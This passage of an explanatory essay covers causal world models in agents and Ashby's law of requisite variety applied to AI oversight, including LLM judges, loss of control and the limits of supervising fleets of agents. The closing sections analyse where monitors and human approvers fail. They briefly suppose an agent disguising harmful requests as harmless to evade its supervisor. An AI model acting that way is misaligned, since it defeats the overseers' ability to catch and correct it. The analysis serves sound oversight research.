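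Suppose a greenhouse has a dehumidifier that runs in 80% of hot hours and 20% of cool ones, and hot and cool hours are equally common. A gardener can pay £1 to shade a seedling for an hour. The seedling is worth £1.50 and dies if left unshaded in a hot hour, so shading is worthwhile if the chance of heat is above two-thirds. When the dehumidifier is running, that chance is 80%, so the gardener shades the seedling whenever it is running.

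Someone then wires the machine to run all the time. The right response depends on why the machine and the heat used to go together:

| Explanation | Chance of heat after the rewiring | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heat switched the machine on | 50% | Never shade |
| The machine's motor heated the greenhouse | 80% | Always shade |

The old records fit both explanations equally well, so a gardener who has only learned how often the machine and the heat occur together cannot know what to do.

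An observer can find out what the gardener believes much as with the robot. Suppose the machine still runs all the time and, with a known probability *q*, a separate heater also makes the hour hot. If the chance of heat is otherwise 50%, the total chance is *q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which reaches two-thirds when *q* is one-third. A gardener who starts shading at that point must be acting on the 50% figure.

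Richens and Everitt use mixtures of changes like this to recover the causal structure of everything that affects the agent's success, including things the agent never observes. Their theorem applies only if the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable. It excludes some environments with finely balanced probabilities, and tasks like heating the vented greenhouse, where one decision is always best. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities are roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the observer may miss some weak influences. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to make nearly optimal decisions.

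Pursuing new goals in a fixed environment requires less knowledge. To plan for any goal, an agent needs only the probability that each action leads to each combined result, such as a hot greenhouse with the machine running. It doesn't need to know whether the heat drives the machine or the machine produces the heat. The direction of influence matters only when something interferes with one of the two. Richens and colleagues use this argument to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. They note that transition probabilities do contain some causal information, because they describe what follows each action. For example, an agent that could switch on only the machine would know whether the greenhouse then became hotter.

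The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that leave the relevant parts of the environment unchanged, such as diagnoses, forecasts and shading that doesn't cool the air. That rules out most regulators, since they are meant to change their environment, as a heater changes the temperature. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction was not essential, and Ceriscioli and Mohan proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). Their example is an industrial robot that moves around a plant, uses tools and transforms products. They also give conditions under which one robust agent's choices provide enough information to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

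### Changes that nobody announces

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent is told what has changed. Unannounced changes are at least as hard to handle, because an agent that could handle them could also handle announced ones by ignoring the announcement. The agent therefore needs a causal model in both cases, but when a change is unannounced, it must also find out what changed.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes that the agent keep joint beliefs about the state of its environment and which change has occurred. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of decisions made with partial information about the state.) Suppose the gardener knows that heat normally switches the dehumidifier on, and thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has wired it to run all the time. If each hour is independent of the last, a normal machine will run ten hours in a row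 about once in 1,000 times. After seeing the dehumidifier run for ten hours in a row, the gardener should raise the 1% to 91%.

Judging by the machine alone, the gardener should stop shading in the seventh hour. That is several hours late, even though the causal model is correct and the reasoning is perfect. The method also requires the right change to be among those considered, so a gardener who never thought of rewiring would keep shading indefinitely.

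If no change on the list fits, the agent has to learn the new probabilities from experience, with the same trade-off between precise and up-to-date estimates as in the frost example. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents must do some of their learning while acting if nobody can model the environment well enough in advance, and that the speed of interaction limits how fast they can learn.

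A causal model can make relearning faster, because a local change affects only a few of its parts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) tested this idea with one cause and one effect. The model with the correct direction of influence adapted much faster when the change was to the cause. When the change was to the effect, the reversed model was systematically faster in some settings. A causal model may therefore be necessary for coping with many kinds of change without being the quickest way to recover from a particular one.

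### Inside trained networks

Researchers who can examine a network's internal activity can alter the model it seems to contain, as in Williams's test, to check whether the network uses it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free network trained on 250 million steps of play. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict particular information from a network's internal activity. From the activity for one square, a probe could usually predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Probes given the board itself did much worse, which suggests that the network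 had computed this information.

The predicted pushes formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network started with a short route, detected that it was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the network by altering these internal plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans of a similar network to its individual components. The network has 96 internal *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. They identified 59 that store planned routes. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%. In 86% of trials,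 the researchers could make the network take a different move of their choosing by changing the channels for box movements.

The network also has parts of a world model in the predictive sense. Some of its connections extend a route by one square in the direction of a push, which amounts to predicting where the box will go. Walls and other obstacles produce negative signals that stop a route or erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can replace it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the route-extending connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 board, which it could not have done with a memorised list of positions.

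These experiments are good evidence that a network can develop and use a model that nobody built into it, but weaker evidence about agents in general. Taufeeque and colleagues found only part of a transition model and could not interpret 21 of the channels. The network repeats the same calculation at every square, which suits a game with the same local rules everywhere. Those rules also never change, so the results do not show how the network would perform if, for example, boxes began to slide until they hit something.

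They also show that a network's choices can be a misleading guide to its internal workings. The network tends to take the shorter of two routes, as it would if it compared their lengths, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of length in the channels. It usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target, and they used this fact to make the network take a longer one. Probes can mislead too, because they pick up activity that merely accompanies a plan. Altering the activity found by a probe for the player's own movements changed the network's move in only 21% of trials, compared with 53% for the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified directly.

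Richens and Everitt describe similar evidence from a language-model architecture. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it kept an internal record of the board. When they changed the record, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in the training data. Zhu suggests that large language models could acquire implicit world models in a similar way, because the text they learn to predict describes many actions and their consequences. This is plausible, but only experiments like the one on Othello can show whether a particular network has a world model.

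Accurate predictions do not prove that a network has learned the law behind them. Richens and Everitt give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately but, according to a study they cite, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold. AlphaFold could still contain a model of folding that nobody has extracted. Kelvin's tide predictor is a clearer example because anyone can inspect its parts. Its wheels reproduce the rhythm of the tides, but nothing in the machine represents gravity or the distance to the Moon.

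The tide predictor works without such a law as long as the Moon stays in its present orbit. If the Moon moved closer, an astronomer could calculate the new tides at once, while the machine's operator would have to wait for new measurements before resetting the wheels. Researchers can test a network similarly by changing the conditions in a way its training data did not cover, giving it a description of the change, and checking whether its predictions are still accurate without further training.

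## Requisite variety in AI systems and their oversight

An AI agent's work has to be checked even if the agent has a good model of its environment. Developers increasingly give this job to a *language-model judge*, another AI system that reads a model's answer and reports any faults. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, treated the judge as a regulator in Ashby's sense and tested what information it needs. Other researchers have applied the law of requisite variety to AI agents and to the people who oversee them, mostly without experiments.

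### A judge with and without the source

In one example, someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey on a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When also given the passages, the judge identified one that gives a range of prices per square foot.

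Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on seven public datasets, including news summaries, translations and answers to questions. They kept the judge and its prompt the same and changed only whether the judge saw the source material. On 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents, they measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document their scores differed by at most 0.022.

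Giving the judge more material did not always help. When it received the source for a different question, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Adding a correct, human-written summary to the original news article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added. Kumar and colleagues think the judge counted any true statement missing from the summary as an error. A reference answer did improve the judge's accuracy on questions with only one right answer.

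The judge also needed little of the source to find errors. When it saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, though it made slightly more false complaints.

### Acting on the judge's reports

In a second set of experiments, a model wrote an answer, received the judge's report on it, and revised the answer once. The largest experiment used 1,080 responses to instructions, with 1,664 requirements in total on matters such as length and format. A program counted how many requirements the responses met before and after revision. The "source" was the instruction in this experiment, background knowledge in question answering, and the problem in arithmetic.

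| Feedback | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact result from a checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instruction task, the uninformed judge's feedback helped the model fix 90 unmet requirements, about as many as the 98 it fixed when told only to revise. But with the feedback, the model also broke 331 requirements it had previously met, compared with 56 when it was told only to revise. In a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of feedback and to 68% after three.

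This judge was given neither the instruction nor the requirements, so it had less information than most judges in real use. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested a judge that was given the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if these were in a separate system prompt. Its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. When they used a judge from another company, its feedback without the source again left the model below its starting point on all three tasks, while its feedback with the source improved all three.

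On arithmetic, telling the model to revise without any feedback did the most damage, more even than bad feedback, and the model made 69 of its 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a requirement by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, so pressure to revise leads it to change right answers.

### How much of this is Ashby's theory?

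Kumar and colleagues describe the judge without the source as an error-controlled regulator, but this overstates what it can do on the instruction task, where it reads the response without knowing the requirements, like a thermostat with no set temperature. The checking program is a better example of error control, and its feedback gave the best result in every column of the table. This does not contradict Ashby, because an error in a text stays until somebody corrects it, much like a constant disturbance, which error control handles well.

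The experiments with different kinds of report bear more directly on the law. A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most 2.32 bits, and it raised the share of requirements met by 3.6 percentage points on the subset of 300, less than the 5.9 points from simply telling the model to revise. The program's list of failed requirements raised the share most, by 7.4 points, although it used fewer distinct reports than any other list of faults. Kumar and colleagues conclude that channel capacity is necessary but far from sufficient. The entropy form of the law already implies this, because a varied report helps only to the extent that it depends on what is wrong. Kumar and colleagues did not measure that dependence in bits, so their results agree with the law but do not test its formula.

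Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote 83 specific predictions, many of them derived from Ashby's theory. They tested 81, and 32 met the standard they had set in advance, while 50 went in the predicted direction. Every prediction that used an information measure to forecast individual items failed or showed no effect. The researchers acknowledge that their design rules "rest on the measurements rather than on the framing". They kept the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot yet confirm when the predictions were written.

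The experiments are strong evidence that a judge needs the relevant source, and that acting on an uninformed judge's reports can do harm. Ashby's theory suggested what to test, but someone who had never heard of it could have run the same comparison for the same practical reasons.

### What an overseer can do and what it will do

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* applies the law on a much larger scale. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, a controller must be able to set and change goals, have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and have enough variety to deal with disturbances. The goals of any people or machines under it must also fit well enough with its own.

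By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. A court swamped with fake evidence may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even if nobody planned that. The definition also doesn't require a controller to determine every detail. A shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep's steps.

The paper distinguishes *intrinsic variety*, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do. A heater that could warm a room in a blizzard will fail to do so if someone has set it never to run at full power. The paper is right that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, because the term *H*(*R*) in the law is the entropy of the responses the regulator actually gives. Responses it never uses add nothing to *H*(*R*).

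The distinction matters for people who supervise AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists the abilities this requires, including interpreting the system's output correctly, overriding it and stopping the system. The paper also cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. *Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians could override the machine but often did not. In the extreme case, a supervisor who approves every request has an effective variety of one response, even if a "refuse" button is available.

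AI can also change what people can do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites evidence that endoscopists who used AI continuously became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can add to the disturbances as well, for example by producing scientific papers faster than anyone can review them.

Some of the paper's examples of too little variety may only be workload problems, like the shoe shop with too few assistants. One such example is a company that can answer one request for information but not a thousand at once. The company lacks variety only if the requests call for different decisions, such as whether to release or withhold each document. People who oversee many AI agents can face either problem, and the two problems need different remedies.

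### Borrowing the law to design agents

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* turns the law into a design principle for agents built on language models. It defines variety as Ashby did and requires an agent's output variety and internal variety each to be at least as large as its environment's. For example, an agent that can only click and type cannot use a program that requires dragging and dropping. The paper adds that a few tools that combine well may provide more variety than many rigid ones. As with the heater's daily sequences, the number of possibilities grows with the number of steps, so three tools used in sequences of ten steps give 59,049 possibilities. The paper reports no experiment and does not measure the variety of the agent or the environment.

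Taken literally, the principle would rule out agents that work. A disk that holds one gigabyte has a variety of 8 billion bits. An agent that can hold a million tokens in context, each with 131,072 possible values, has 17 million bits of variety in its working text, about a five-hundredth as much. It can still rename a file on that disk, because nearly all the disk's contents are irrelevant to the task. The paper comes closer to Ashby when it recommends that an agent work within a smaller set of task-relevant states. The drag-and-drop example is sound for a different reason. None of the agent's available responses has the right effect, and adding ten more ways of clicking would not change that.

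In *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, Kant (2025) proposes training and testing agents in a computer game about building automated factories. Kant states the law in terms of sets instead of numbers, so a factory is viable as long as the set of things its environment may do falls within the set it can handle. The factory should extend the set it can handle before the environment changes, then drop what it no longer needs, because maintaining spare variety takes a lot of resources.

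Comparing sets avoids adding responses of the wrong kind, but it comes close to defining success as the ability to handle whatever happens. Kant's account of the law doesn't quantify either set. The game would allow a measurement, though, because researchers can introduce disruptions and change the objectives while an agent plays. They could list breakdowns and shortages, record which ones a factory survives, and then change the list. Kant points out that SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix faults in software, doesn't examine whether they can keep a system working as its requirements change.

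*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) treats variety as the number of discrete states in the regulator and in the system, and good regulation as a one-to-one match between them. It illustrates this with diagrams of two invented cases. In one, a regulator with three states faces a system with six. In the other, a regulator with twenty states faces a system with three, and Alicea and colleagues argue that the surplus introduces ambiguity.

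Neither Ashby's law nor the good regulator theorem requires a one-to-one match. In the first greenhouse, two heater settings were enough for four kinds of weather. The law also sets no upper limit on a regulator's variety. Seventeen unused states may waste memory or slow learning, but that would depend on the learning method.

Kumar and colleagues showed the judge none of an instruction's requirements, a random 63% of them, or all of them. After one revision, the share of requirements met fell by 12 percentage points when the judge saw none, and rose by 4.2 points when it saw 63% and 4.8 points when it saw all of them. The partial list gave most of the benefit, although this was a single experiment, and it was in a different format from the full instruction.

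### Does the law show that human oversight must fail?

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that, because of Ashby's law, unaided human oversight of company AI agents "fails structurally". Under their proposed test for real oversight, the variety of the human overseers, multiplied by the amplification their tools provide, must at least equal the agents' peak variety.

The argument is easy to make precise when the task is approving requests. Suppose 200 agents each ask permission for an action once a minute, and a supervisor should refuse 5% of the requests. If the requests are independent, the correct decisions have an entropy of about 57 bits a minute. A supervisor who reads one request every ten seconds and answers yes or no supplies at most 6 bits a minute, and so cannot decide every request correctly, however skilled or conscientious.

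The conclusion depends on that goal. Suppose only one request in fifty concerns something irreversible, such as deleting the last copy of a file, and the company can tolerate reversible mistakes. A fixed rule could send the irreversible requests to the supervisor, who would receive about four a minute and have time for six. The other 196 would go through automatically, including roughly ten that should have been refused. The company would have to find and reverse those later, but the law would no longer rule out the arrangement.

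The company could also take away the agents' ability to delete files. This would protect the company as the shell protects the tortoise, but it would make the agents less useful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a similar trade-off at a delivery company. Limiting the drivers' discretion helps keep their work in line with the company's goals but leaves them less able to deal with surprises on the road.

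So an overseer does not have to match every state of an AI system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly defines a human overseer as someone who must be prepared and able to monitor the system and intervene, but need not take part in every decision. The overseer must, however, be able to tell cases apart unless one response is acceptable for all of them. Kumar and colleagues use nearly the same condition to define an adequate judge. The judge that could not see the passages about building costs did not meet this condition, because the same reply would have been correct with other passages.

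The multiplication that Telukunta and colleagues propose can also be read in two ways. If tools multiply a supervisor's four possible responses by ten, the supervisor has 40 responses. If they multiply bits instead, the supervisor's 2 bits become 20, or 1,048,576 responses. Either way, the tools must provide responses that actually differ. A master switch that stops all 200 agents together is powerful but adds only one response. An automatic monitor that reads each request and applies the supervisor's policy can make 200 separate decisions a minute, as Ashby's thermostat made thousands of corrections for its builder. The law then applies to the monitor, which needs its own information about every request.

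*The CASE Framework* backs its wider argument with surveys of published failures, software tools and company deployments. It found, for instance, that 82% of documented agent failures involved more than one level of the organisation, from single agents up to whole fleets. That may be a good reason to coordinate safeguards, but it doesn't measure how much variety the overseers or the agents had.

Counting a supervisor's possible responses can miss the problem of speed. If an agent takes 100 actions a second and a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a problem and press "stop", the agent takes another 1,000 actions before it stops. A stop button is a form of error control and suits cases where those actions do little harm or are easy to reverse. Requiring approval in advance is closer to cause control, but the agent then has to wait.

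The law can also make oversight look easier than it is, because it covers the information that has to reach the response but not the work of extracting it. If one action in a million is disastrous, identifying it takes only about 20 bits, which a supervisor could type in a few seconds. But if the only way to find it is to read every action, at ten seconds each, the search would take 116 days without a break. More time doesn't help if an agent can make a harmful request look exactly like a harmless one. The supervisor's decision then carries no information about the harm, and only another source of evidence would help.

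The law can therefore show that a given number of responses or bits is too few only after someone has specified the cases, the acceptable outcomes and the effect of each response. Without those details, the claim that people cannot oversee AI because it is faster or more complex is an analogy. The claim may still be true, because a person may not understand what an agent is doing or an agent may try to evade its supervisor, but those possibilities need their own evidence.

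The details also change as agents acquire new tools and companies use the agents for new purposes. A request to send a file may be harmless until the agent gains access to customers' records. An overseer who still treats all such requests alike will then approve some harmful ones. Kumar and colleagues propose that an adequate judge must revise its model when the system it checks changes, including when it is told of a change in advance. None of their experiments tested a judge that receives such notice.
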